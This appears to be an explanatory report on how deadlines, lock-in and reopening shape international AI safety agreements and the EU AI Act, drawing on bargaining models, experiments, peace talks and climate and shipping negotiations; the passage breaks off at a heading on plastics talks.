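# Deadlines, lock-in and reopening risk in negotiating international AI safety agreements

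## The life of an agreement, and the AI commitments that exist

International AI safety agreements are understandings between governments about how they will develop, test, share or restrict artificial intelligence. The current series began in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and endorsed a joint declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Over the same period, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote a treaty on AI, the EU passed an AI law, and the United Nations set up a forum and a scientific panel on AI.

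Governments negotiate all of these under deadlines. A summit ends on a fixed day, a negotiator's authority lapses, or an election replaces the people who made the promise. Timing still matters after signature, because a treaty usually binds no one until enough states ratify it, and its members can often leave on a few months' notice. How long a commitment on frontier AI lasts will depend a good deal on these deadlines and on who can suspend them.

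### Deadlines, fallbacks, lock-in and reopening

A deadline is a date after which the parties lose something if they have not agreed. EU lawmakers faced one in the summer of 2026. Unless they passed an amendment before 2 August, the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems would start to apply as written. Many dates that diplomats call deadlines are only targets, because nothing happens when they pass. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), observers expected that summit's declaration on a Friday and it came out late on Saturday. Nobody lost anything by the delay, and 88 countries and organisations endorsed the text, including the United States and China.

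The fallback is what each party gets if the deadline passes without agreement. For the EU lawmakers, the original Act would have applied on its original dates, so anyone who liked it had little reason to hurry.

Lock-in is any feature that makes a commitment hard or slow to undo, such as a rule that members must give three months' notice before leaving.

Reopening is renewed bargaining over terms that the parties had already settled. Parties sometimes plan it by including a clause that requires a review on a fixed date. UN members, for example, will review the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in 2027 and 2028 (Inter-Parliamentary Union, *Geneva AI Governance Week*, 2026). Unplanned reopening happens when a party goes back on settled text. The EU did this to its own law in 2026, when it delayed duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry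 and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

Under a review clause, each government knows before it signs what it will have to defend, and when. In an unplanned reopening, the party that wants the change chooses the timing, and the others have to guess whether it would leave the agreement if they refused.

### From mandate to withdrawal

A full treaty passes through nine stages, and weaker texts skip several of them. The statement on AI that governments endorsed at the Paris summit in February 2025 is one of the weaker texts, while the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to protect human rights and democracy, is a full treaty.

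**Mandate.** Negotiators first need authority from a body that can withhold it, narrow it or let it run out. For the Paris summit, the EU's member governments authorised the European Commission on 2 December 2024 to negotiate on the Union's behalf, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). UN mandates have clearer time limits. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has a three-year remit, while the dialogue, which first met in July 2026, is authorised to hold only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A mandate also limits what negotiators may produce. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe the dialogue as "a non-negotiating format"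 that does not draft binding treaties. They would like it to deliver a roadmap with annexes that governments can negotiate, which is hard to reconcile with that mandate.

**Negotiation.** The deadline for agreeing a summit statement is the summit's opening day. The Commission showed EU governments drafts of the Paris statement on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and sent them the final version on 4 February, six days before leaders met. Where talks require consensus, any participant can block the text. A government that dislikes a summit statement has less power, because it can only decline to sign while the others go ahead. In Paris, 58 countries signed without the United States and the United Kingdom, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

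**Adoption.** Negotiators then fix the wording. The timing depends on the adopting body's calendar, because a text that misses one session waits for the next. The Council of Europe (2024) adopted its convention at a ministerial session in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. A summit statement ends at this stage, because governments endorse it and no legal step follows.

**Signature.** By signing, a government signals that it intends to join a treaty, but it does not yet take on the treaty's obligations. No government can stop another from signing. Ten signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. By late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026. There is no deadline for signing, but only Council of Europe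 members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft the text can sign. Other states, including China, can join only after the convention is in force, and only if every party agrees to invite them.

**Ratification** is the formal consent to be bound, and its timing depends on domestic politics. Parliaments can stop it. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, two days short of two years after the convention's adoption. No signatory has to ratify by any particular date, so a government that has lost interest can do nothing instead of refusing.

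**Entry into force.** A treaty starts to bind once enough signatories have ratified it. The Council of Europe (2024) convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. No single signatory can block it, but it stays out of force if too many of them wait. The Dutch Treaty Database lists one ratification, by the EU, which does not count as a member state. Had four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would still bind nobody before 1 April 2027.

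The Dutch Treaty Database shows no ratification of the convention by the United Kingdom or Norway, and does not list France as a signatory. However, an August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) named all three among the states that had ratified, and announced that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. There are also no "Geneva accords" on AI and no 120-nation AI treaty, though some websites describe them. All 193 UN members had a seat at the Global Dialogue, a meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026, but it is not a negotiating forum.

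**Application.** Governments now have to do what they promised, and the deadline is whatever reporting date the treaty sets. Each party to the convention must submit its first report within two years of joining. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities, but for private companies each one files a declaration choosing either to apply the convention's principles or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first and Ukraine the second, while the EU pointed to its AI Act. A party may amend its declaration at any time, so within the limits of its existing human rights obligations, a government could loosen its approach to AI companies without asking anyone.

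**Review.** The parties to the convention will meet as a Conference of the Parties, with no fixed schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers (the member governments' decision-making body) asks. This is weaker than a review clause. Amending the text is harder than calling a meeting, because the Committee of Ministers must approve the amendment and every party must then accept it, so any one party can block it.

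**Expiry or withdrawal.** Some agreements end on a set date unless the parties renew them. The convention has no such date, but a party can leave at any time by writing to the Secretary General, and no other party can prevent it. The departing party's obligations end on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so it remains bound for three to four months. Because changing the convention requires every party's agreement, a party that wants different terms would get further by threatening to leave than by proposing an amendment.

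### The AI instruments in force and on paper

The four summit texts have no machinery of this kind. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses verbs such as "resolve" and "encourage", and its only mention of a future date is the hope of "meeting again in 2024". New Zealand joined it almost a year late, in October 2024, without formal accession.

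The Seoul summit produced three texts, all of them in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration and a statement on safety science, and 27 countries and the EU agreed a ministerial statement. The ministers came closest to a schedule, planning to identify the thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This was a target, with no penalty for missing it.

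The EU classed the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) moved further from binding commitments. The copy on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade describes nearly every initiative it mentions as "voluntary" and never uses the word "frontier". That copy lists 87 countries, the EU and one UN agency, while the Indian government magazine New India Samachar (2026) later gave the total as 91.

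The most recent commitment is a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents. The US government announced it after a summit in September 2026, as Axios reported that month in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions".

| Instrument | Date | Does it bind? | End or review date | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | No | None | No procedure; a government stops acting on it |
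| Seoul Declaration, Statement of Intent and Ministerial Statement | 21–22 May 2024 | No | None; a target for risk-threshold proposals before February 2025 | No procedure |
| Paris statement | 10–11 February 2025 | No | None | No procedure |
| New Delhi Declaration | 18–19 February 2026 | No | None | No procedure |
| Council of Europe convention | Adopted 17 May 2024, open for signature since 5 September 2024 | Not yet: one ratification of the five it needs (late October 2026) | No end date and no fixed review | Written notice, effective after three to four months |
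| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | Yes, across the EU | No end date; as adopted, a Commission evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after | A member state would have to leave the EU |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created August 2025, first session 6–7 July 2026 | No | Last session under the current mandate in May 2027 | A state stops attending |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Created August 2025, first report July 2026 | No | Three-year remit | Does not arise: its members are experts, not states |
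| US-China AI incident channel | Announced September 2026 | No treaty | None known | Either government stops using it |

None of these instruments caps how capable a model a country may build, or how much computing power a developer may use to train it. The EU AI Act comes nearest. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also request that a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a developer that does not comply. These obligations apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. But the Act regulates access to one market and does not stop a company from training the same model and using it elsewhere.

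The Council of Europe convention would add little on this point even if it were in force. It excludes national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what worries people about frontier AI falls within these exclusions because it happens in laboratories before release or in military programmes.

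The gap matters most for the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel's first report put the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Nothing in the table legally binds either government. China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026, and Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

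The weaker texts still have advantages. They are quick, with ten weeks between the EU's mandate and the Paris summit, and they attract governments that would never sign a treaty with obligations. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi text. In return, the governments gave up lock-in. The United States endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, stayed out of the Paris one and returned for New Delhi, without ever having to give notice.

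## Why agreements are struck at the deadline, and what haste costs

Governments could join some AI summit texts and skip others because staying out had almost no consequences for them. When failure does have consequences, negotiators tend to hold back for weeks or months and then settle in the last hours. Economists explain this largely by secrecy. Each side has good reason to hide how much it wants a deal, since the other side will ask more of a party that looks eager.

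### Bargaining against a clock

William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz model bargaining under a deadline in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (2013). One side makes a series of offers, which the other can only accept or refuse. Only the side receiving the offers knows what an agreement is worth to it. If it has accepted nothing by the deadline, both sides receive a fallback.

Suppose one government wants another to accept inspections of its data centres. More intrusive inspections benefit the first government more and require the second to give up more, so the two bargain over intrusiveness as a buyer and seller bargain over a price. The second government would also benefit from a treaty, but the first cannot tell by how much.

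The proposer starts by asking a lot. A counterpart that values the treaty highly accepts early, because it would lose more from delay than it would gain from further haggling. A refusal therefore suggests that the counterpart values the treaty less, so the proposer lowers its demand. The proposer would do better if it could commit to one tough demand, but nobody would believe it, because after each refusal it is tempted to ask for slightly less. Demands therefore fall over time, and agreements come gradually.

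The proposer has no time to improve on its last offer before the deadline, so the counterpart has to compare that offer with its fallback instead of with next week's offer. Counterparts that were holding out for slightly better terms now accept. Across many negotiations, a few agreements are therefore reached early and many are reached at the deadline.

### The final offer in numbers

Suppose the counterpart values an agreement at v, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two sides agree on a price p, the proposer gets p and the counterpart gets v − p. If the talks fail, the proposer gets αv and the counterpart gets βv, so α and β are the shares of v that each side keeps.

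The counterpart accepts if v − p is more than βv, which means that v must exceed p/(1−β). Call that cut-off c. To produce a given cut-off, the proposer has to ask for p = (1−β)c. It collects this price when v is above c, which happens with probability 1 − c, and it collects αv when v is below c. Its expected payoff is

(1−β)c(1−c) + αc²/2,

where the second term adds up the fallback over all the valuations that lead to a refusal. A proposer that raises c gets more from those who still accept and loses those who no longer do. The best cut-off is the point where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative, (1−β)(1−2c) + αc, equals zero. Solving for c gives

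c = (1−β) / (2(1−β) − α).

If failure leaves both sides with nothing, c is 0.5 and half of the possible counterparts accept the final offer. If each side keeps 25% of the value, c rises to 0.6 and 40% accept. If each keeps 40% of the value, only 25% accept. If each keeps 50%, the two fallbacks together are worth as much as the agreement, c reaches 1 and nobody accepts.

The share of agreements reached before the deadline also depends on how much value a deal loses through delay. Suppose a deal on the last day is worth about a tenth less than the same deal on the first (rT = 0.1, where r is the discount rate and T the length of the talks). Two conditions then determine how quickly early agreements arrive. First, the proposer cannot gain by conceding faster, so its expected payoff at any moment equals what it would get by waiting and making only the final offer. Second, the keenest remaining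 counterpart must be indifferent between accepting now and waiting an instant for a better offer. Together, these conditions imply that a share exp(−(e^(rT) − 1)/p) of the possible counterparts is still holding out at the deadline, with p = (1−β)c as before.

| Share of the value each side keeps if talks fail | Holdouts who accept the final offer | Talks that end in agreement | Agreements struck at the deadline |
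|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 59% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 53% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 41% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

These figures illustrate Fuchs and Skrzypacz's general result: a worse fallback leads to more agreement, and a larger share of it comes at the last moment. The bottom row resembles a summit where nobody loses anything if talks fail. The 19% who agree do so early, to avoid waiting, and if waiting does no harm either, none agree.

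Governments do sign agreements at summits where they would lose little by failing. The formula suggests how this can happen when only the host minds failing. If the host has nothing without a deal (α = 0), the cut-off is 0.5 and half the guests accept, whatever their fallback is worth. Their fallback does affect how much the host can ask for, which is (1−β)/2. The host can ask for 0.5 when the guests also lose everything by failing, but only 0.05 when they keep nine-tenths of the value without a deal. It gets as many signatures in the second case as in the first, for a tenth of the content. This describes the New Delhi declaration fairly well.

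A host that wants more content in an agreement needs a fallback that the guests dislike. EU lawmakers had one in the original AI Act when they agreed in May 2026 to amend it. But a harsh fallback hurts the parties if they still fail to agree. In the top row of the table, 41% of talks end with both sides getting nothing.

The model gives each negotiator one counterpart, though a treaty may have dozens of parties, and assumes everyone believes the deadline is final. Negotiators who expect an extension will treat the final offer as one more offer, and climate talks did continue for six more years after Copenhagen failed in 2009, until Paris. Better procedure also can't fully overcome secrecy. *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (2018) proves that when only one side knows how much there is to share, no equilibrium (a pattern of play that neither side wants to change) is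 both equal and efficient for every possible amount.

### Evidence from wage talks and the laboratory

The bunching of agreements near the deadline is well established. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker showed it in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), in which pairs of people used computers to negotiate how to split a set of lottery tickets and got nothing if time ran out. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) reports that this bunching varied much less between versions of the game than the terms of the agreements did. It also cites a sample of American civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

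Labour negotiators have the same reputation for settling just before the old contract expires. In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (1992), Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy studied 5,002 American negotiations covering large groups of workers between 1970 and 1989. When a contract expires, the union can strike, or it can hold out, meaning that its members keep working under the old terms while talks continue. Holdouts were much more common than strikes. Unions were more likely to strike after inflation had eroded the old wage, or when unemployment was falling and workers had other options. The expiry of a contract is therefore a real deadline only for a union that is ready to strike. For other unions it is a target date, because they can tolerate the old terms while they negotiate.

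An international agreement on frontier models would start from a status quo that many governments find tolerable, so a deadline could put less pressure on them to agree. For example, an expiry date on something like the US-China incident channel would not create much pressure if both governments could keep using the channel after that date.

A deadline can also change how much each side gets. Gneezy and colleagues gave pairs of players 25 tokens, worth five cents each, to divide. One player made offers and could keep raising them until the other accepted. If the proposer gave up, neither earned anything. In theory, with no time limit, the responder should end up with 24 of the 25 tokens, because the proposer will always offer one more to save the deal. With a time limit, the proposer should wait until the last second and offer a single token. Actual deals were far from both extremes but moved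 in the predicted direction. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with three minutes and 10.5 with one minute.

The deadlines also led to more failed negotiations. Players reached agreement in 262 of 300 games without a time limit (87%), in 359 of 450 with a three-minute limit (80%) and in 351 of 450 with a one-minute limit (78%). Although the deadlines favoured the side making the offers, they also left that side with nothing more often.

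An experiment with 360 students at Bilkent University in Ankara in 2014 and 2015 was a sharper test of haste. Students worked in pairs, playing department heads who had to divide a salary budget. The experimenters had ranked them with a general knowledge quiz, and both students knew that in the past the better performer had received 14,000 points and the other 7,000. Better performers tended to open by proposing that same division, while the others tended to propose something close to an equal split. Some pairs had ten minutes to agree and others had ninety seconds, and a pair that failed to agree earned nothing from the bargaining.

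Four of the 89 pairs with ten minutes failed to agree (4.5%), compared with 22 of the 70 pairs with ninety seconds (31%) and 38% of a smaller group with 45 seconds. The hurried pairs had enough time to type, since they still exchanged about five proposals on average. They also began about as far apart as the unhurried pairs and made concessions of similar size. Haste made agreement less likely but had little effect on the terms, as the better performer got about 60% in both groups when pairs did agree. Haste seemed to hurt pairs that began far apart the most, although the statistical evidence for that is not firm.

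This conflicts with the older literature. Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that high time pressure made negotiators concede more and made agreement more likely. The kind of negotiation may explain the difference. In the pooled results, time pressure had less effect on negotiators' strategy when the talks were complex or the opponent was inflexible. Rewards for good performance also weakened its effect on cooperation. The Bilkent students were playing for money and had two rival ideas of fairness to defend.

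Talks on frontier AI would probably resemble the Bilkent game more than the simple ones. If the United States and China were to negotiate a limit on computing power, they could start from present shares, which favour the United States, or from equal shares. The United States would consider the first fair, and China the second. Parties who disagree about what is fair need time to reach a compromise, and a short deadline takes that time away.

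### Whether hurried agreements last

These experiments ended when the bargaining did, so they cannot show whether haste produces fragile agreements. The closest thing to a systematic comparison of real negotiations concerns peace talks. *Time to Agree* (Pinfari, 2010), a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, compares 68 negotiation episodes in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005.

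Pinfari separates practical deadlines, which the parties do not control, from artificial ones, which a party or a mediator sets as a tactic. Practical deadlines include coming elections, the end of a ceasefire or peacekeeping mandate, and symbolic dates such as anniversaries. Artificial deadlines, many of which are only targets, include published target dates, summits in a foreign country, and outside deals that threaten to close a window of opportunity. Pinfari scored each of these 0, 1 or 2 in every episode and counted a total of 2 within either group as substantial time pressure.

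The durability score runs from 0 to 1. An agreement scores 1 if it ended the conflict at once, the peace held for five years and nobody renounced it. It scores 0 if it collapsed within a year. An agreement that worked at first but failed within five years scores below 0.5, and one that survived a violent first year scores above 0.5. For the most recent agreements, Pinfari used three years instead of five.

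About 62% of the episodes took place under substantial artificial pressure, mostly because a third country was hosting a summit. Only about one in ten faced substantial practical pressure. Pinfari then used fuzzy-set analysis to look for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany a given outcome. A consistency score of 1 means that every case with the combination also shows the outcome.

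Time pressure went together with broad agreements when the two sides were also in a "mutually hurting stalemate", a war that both are suffering from and neither can win (consistency 0.79). The only combination involving time pressure that went together with durable agreements was low pressure in a less severe conflict (0.80). Pinfari concludes that deadlines may help produce an agreement but tend to shorten its life.

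The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The low-pressure combination contributes less than 2% on its own, because other combinations already account for nearly all the durable agreements it covers. The 43 episodes that had a hurting stalemate allow a closer comparison. Some of these also had complex issues, complex decision-making and large cultural differences. Four such episodes had little artificial pressure and six had a lot, and the consistency with durable agreement was 0.98 in both groups. In the most intense conflicts with strong outside involvement, artificial deadlines were even associated with durable agreements.

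So few episodes faced practical deadlines that their absence from the combinations Pinfari links to durability is only weak evidence that they are worse. The scores also rest on one researcher's judgement, and the episodes are not independent. Eight of the 68 come from the war on the island of Bougainville in Papua New Guinea. Pinfari accepts that time pressure contributes less to the results than the complexity of the issues or of the decision-making.

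Bougainville suggests how a lack of hurry might help. New Zealand, which hosted talks between the island's factions at Burnham in 1997, refused to set deadlines. The rebel groups were divided, and the extra time let them reach agreement among themselves before they negotiated with the government. The truce that followed received the top durability score, while the 1990 ceasefire and a 1991 declaration each scored 0.4.

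A country negotiating over frontier AI has a defence ministry, a trade ministry and several large companies, and they are unlikely to want the same treaty. If its diplomats rush to sign before these groups have settled their differences, whoever lost out has a reason to push for reopening the treaty.

### Dayton and Camp David

Pinfari's comparison of two American-led summits helps show when a deadline works. In November 1995 the United States brought the presidents of Serbia, Croatia and Bosnia to an air force base near Dayton, Ohio, to end the Bosnian war. In July 2000 President Clinton brought the Israeli and Palestinian leaders, Ehud Barak and Yasser Arafat, to Camp David. In both cases the mediators kept the press out, told the parties that this was their last chance, and insisted at first that there was no fixed end date. Dayton produced a peace agreement after three weeks, while Camp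 David ended after two weeks without an agreement.

At Dayton the mediators began with Eastern Slavonia, a territorial dispute between Croatia and Serbia that was already close to settlement, and the parties resolved it by the tenth day. By the seventeenth day, negotiators had completed five of the agreement's eleven annexes and were close to finishing several others. Heavy time pressure came only in the last few days, when the main problem left was the map of Bosnia. Serbia wanted 49% of the territory for the Bosnian Serbs, and the mediators were offering 45%.

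At Camp David the parties took up every issue on the first day, including Jerusalem, refugees, borders and security. Clinton suggested sending the less important issues to committees, but the Palestinians wanted progress on the central ones first. All the central issues were still unresolved on the last day.

Some deadlines were also more binding than others. The Americans at Dayton missed two of their own deadlines, but they made the final one public by calling a press conference. More importantly, they could credibly threaten to walk away and leave the talks to the Europeans. On the last morning the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, tried three solutions in an hour for the disputed town of Brčko, and the parties agreed to send it to arbitration. This let them meet the deadline without settling the hardest question, which may be the most common way of meeting one.

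Clinton's deadline at Camp David was his departure for a G8 summit in Japan. The mediators asked the delegations to pack their bags, a bluff that had already failed at Dayton. At midnight the delegations unpacked, and the talks continued without the president. Clinton was under more time pressure than his guests because he was in the last months of his presidency and an election campaign was approaching. Arafat had reason to expect a second summit at which the Americans would be more desperate. In the bargaining model, Clinton was an eager host whose guests had a tolerable fallback.

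The two cases differed in more than their deadlines, and the deadlines may not have been the main difference. NATO had bombed the Bosnian Serbs that summer, and Serbia badly wanted an end to UN sanctions, so the Serb side had much to lose if Dayton failed. Pinfari acknowledges that the stalemate in Bosnia, and the lack of one in the Israeli-Palestinian case, could alone explain the different results.

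The Dayton agreement also left some of the parties angry or excluded. Milošević and the Croatian president, Franjo Tudjman, made the decisive choices about Bosnia, and the Bosnian prime minister, Haris Silajdžić, stormed out of a late session. The Bosnian Serb delegates learned the exact terms shortly before the signing ceremony and boycotted it. The agreement still held in that the war did not resume. A treaty with an inspection regime seems less likely to succeed after such a start, because it would depend on the willing cooperation of people treated this way.

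### From wages and wars to technology treaties

Mediators turn to deadlines when talks are stuck. Pinfari cites earlier research in which time pressure was more likely when the disputants were intransigent. If that is right, hurried agreements would collapse more often even if haste did no harm, because the conflicts behind them were harder from the start. Artificial pressure made no visible difference among complex conflicts, which fits this suspicion, although that comparison rests on only ten episodes. The laboratory results avoid this problem because the experimenters chose the time limits. That makes them the better evidence that short deadlines can cause talks to fail, but they do not show how long an agreement lasts.

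Agreements meant to last may also take longer to negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time. A treaty that took years to negotiate might therefore last because the parties always intended it to, rather than because they negotiated slowly.

Each body of evidence also comes from a setting that differs from negotiations over a technology treaty. A union and an employer bargain again every few years under rules they know, and a court can enforce the result. Neither is true of governments negotiating about frontier AI for the first time. The laboratory pairs had only small sums at stake and did not need a parliament to ratify their agreements.

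Peace talks are a closer parallel to AI negotiations, since governments make the promises and no court enforces them. But the parties to a war are usually already suffering from it, which is why a stalemate matters so much in Pinfari's results. The United States and China are not suffering comparably from the lack of an AI treaty. Most of their possible losses are in the future, and each may hope that the other will lose more. They are therefore nearer to the lower rows of the table, and setting a summit date will not change that.

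Failure could also be harder to detect in an AI agreement. When a peace agreement breaks down, fighting resumes and researchers can count the deaths, but a government could secretly break a limit on training runs inside a data centre. An AI agreement could therefore stay in place on paper long after one party had stopped observing it, and it would still count as a success on a durability score like Pinfari's.

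Of these findings, the bunching of agreements at the deadline is the most likely to carry over to AI negotiations, because it appears among students, litigants and trade unions alike. It is plausible but unproven that haste makes agreements less durable. On that evidence, governments that want a frontier AI agreement would do well to copy the order of work at Dayton. Technical staff could first settle definitions, ways of measuring computing power and inspection methods without a deadline, and leaders could then face a firm date with only a few political numbers left to agree. Missing that date would also have to harm every government, not just the one hosting the summit.

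## What happens when a deadline is missed

Few negotiations have a deadline that would hurt every government if missed, and many overrun. The outcome depends largely on who can set a new date and whether they can do so by vote. After the Copenhagen climate conference failed in 2009, governments set a new deadline and met it. Shipping negotiators voted to adjourn for a year and came back to a weaker text. Plastics negotiators continued without a deadline, and health negotiators moved their hardest issue into an annex to finish later. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a mandate ran out and governments replaced it with a vague one.

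The existing rules, or the lack of them, stay in place while governments talk. Extra time therefore tends to help the party that is comfortable without an agreement, which in the bargaining model is the one with the good fallback.

### Copenhagen to Paris

In Bali in December 2007, the parties to the UN climate convention gave themselves two years to agree on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. Those limits ran until the end of 2012, and negotiators wanted to leave time for ratification, so they aimed to reach agreement at the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, three years before the limits expired. Missing that target was humiliating, but no obligation lapsed as a result.

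Delegates came to Copenhagen with two parallel negotiations, one on extending Kyoto and one on everything else. The United States had never ratified Kyoto, and developing countries did not want to give it up. Neither negotiation had produced a text that ministers could finish. More than a hundred heads of state and government arrived for the closing days, and some two dozen of them wrote a short accord. When the Danish hosts took it to the full conference on the last night, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela objected, some to the content and some to the way a small group had written it. The convention's members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they need consensus for nearly everything, and the conference could only "take note" of the accord.

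The content of the Copenhagen Accord survived the missed deadline. The accord had no legal standing, but it asked governments to submit emission pledges by 31 January 2010, and most large emitters did, including the United States and China. In Cancún that December, the conference adopted most of it as formal decisions, including the goal of limiting warming to 2°C and the promise of $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. Bolivia objected again, but the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who was chairing, ruled that consensus did not give one country a right of veto and declared the decisions adopted.

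Cancún left the question of a new treaty open. In Durban in 2011, governments settled it by giving themselves until 2015 to write an agreement that would apply from 2020. The EU had some leverage because Kyoto's limits were about to expire. Developing countries wanted a second round of limits, and the EU would accept one only if everybody agreed to negotiate a treaty covering all large emitters. The conference ran about a day and a half over time while the EU and India argued over whether the result had to be binding. They agreed on "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", which both could accept because it was ambiguous.

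The procedure changed in four ways between Copenhagen and Paris, and the new order of work resembled Dayton's. A single negotiation replaced the two parallel ones. Governments announced their emission targets before the conference, in response to a request they had agreed in Warsaw in 2013, so negotiators did not have to settle the most contentious numbers in Paris. More than 180 countries had announced targets by the time the conference ended. Negotiators completed an official draft in February 2015, ten months ahead, which met the convention's rule that members must see a proposed protocol six months before they adopt it. About 150 leaders came for the opening day to give their ministers political backing, and then went home. The conference adopted the agreement on 12 December 2015, one day late.

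Better procedure may not be the main reason Paris succeeded where Copenhagen had failed. The United States and China jointly announced their targets in November 2014, and without that Paris would probably have failed too, even with a better calendar. The terms had also become easier to accept. Many governments had gone to Copenhagen hoping for binding targets, whereas in Paris each government chose its own target and took on no legal duty to reach it. The large emitters, which had wanted this arrangement all along, gained most from the six-year delay. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly a tenth in that time, and low-lying island states had the most to lose from that.

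### An adjournment by vote: shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can make decisions by vote. In April 2025 it voted 63 to 16 to approve a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a global standard for marine fuels with a price on emissions. This cleared the text for a formal adoption vote six months later. In the meantime, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. When governments met in October, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

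Adjourning required a simple majority of those voting, while adopting the framework required two-thirds. If the same 106 countries had split the same way on adoption, supporters would have needed 71 votes and had 49. Even if every abstaining country had joined them, they would have had 70 of 127 votes, or 55%. Some governments that voted to adjourn might have supported adoption if forced to choose, so it isn't certain that the framework would have failed, but the adjournment may have saved it from outright defeat.

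The extra year did not produce a majority for adoption. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reports that the framework was mostly unchanged after another round of talks in early September 2026, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers. But the next working group ended with no agreed text and a new legal objection. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations argued that mandatory payments had no place in the treaty annex the framework would amend. The IMO had kept 4 December free to resume the adjourned session and vote, but on 30 November it extended its regular committee meeting to fill that day, so the vote could not be held then.

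The committee agreed on an outline for a new legal text instead. Under that outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from January 2030, according to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. Governments will negotiate on the new text in April 2027 and will not return to the version they approved in 2025. The new text weakens the earlier measures, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). A one-year adjournment has led to a two-year delay and an unplanned reopening of settled terms. Schuler (2026) described this combination while the talks were still under way, in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*.

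Gao reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the choice not to vote by arguing that forcing a decision would make the later work harder, because governments still have to write guidelines and set up verification and certification. His argument is serious because a fuel standard depends on the countries that register and inspect ships. But not voting also lets a determined minority stop a measure that the rules allow a majority to pass. Most countries supported the core design, including the fuel targets and a fund for the revenue, and World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the lack of progress to differences with a handful of countries.

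The delay benefited the governments that oppose a mandatory carbon price, above all the United States and Saudi Arabia. The United States has proposed voluntary rewards instead. Shipowners did not gain, although the rules would have cost them money. The International Chamber of Shipping, their trade association, wants a single global rule so that companies can justify investing billions of dollars in new ships and fuels. It also worries that ships will pay several national carbon prices for the same emissions, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The only benefit it saw in the week was that governments were cooperating again.

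### Talks with no date: plastics

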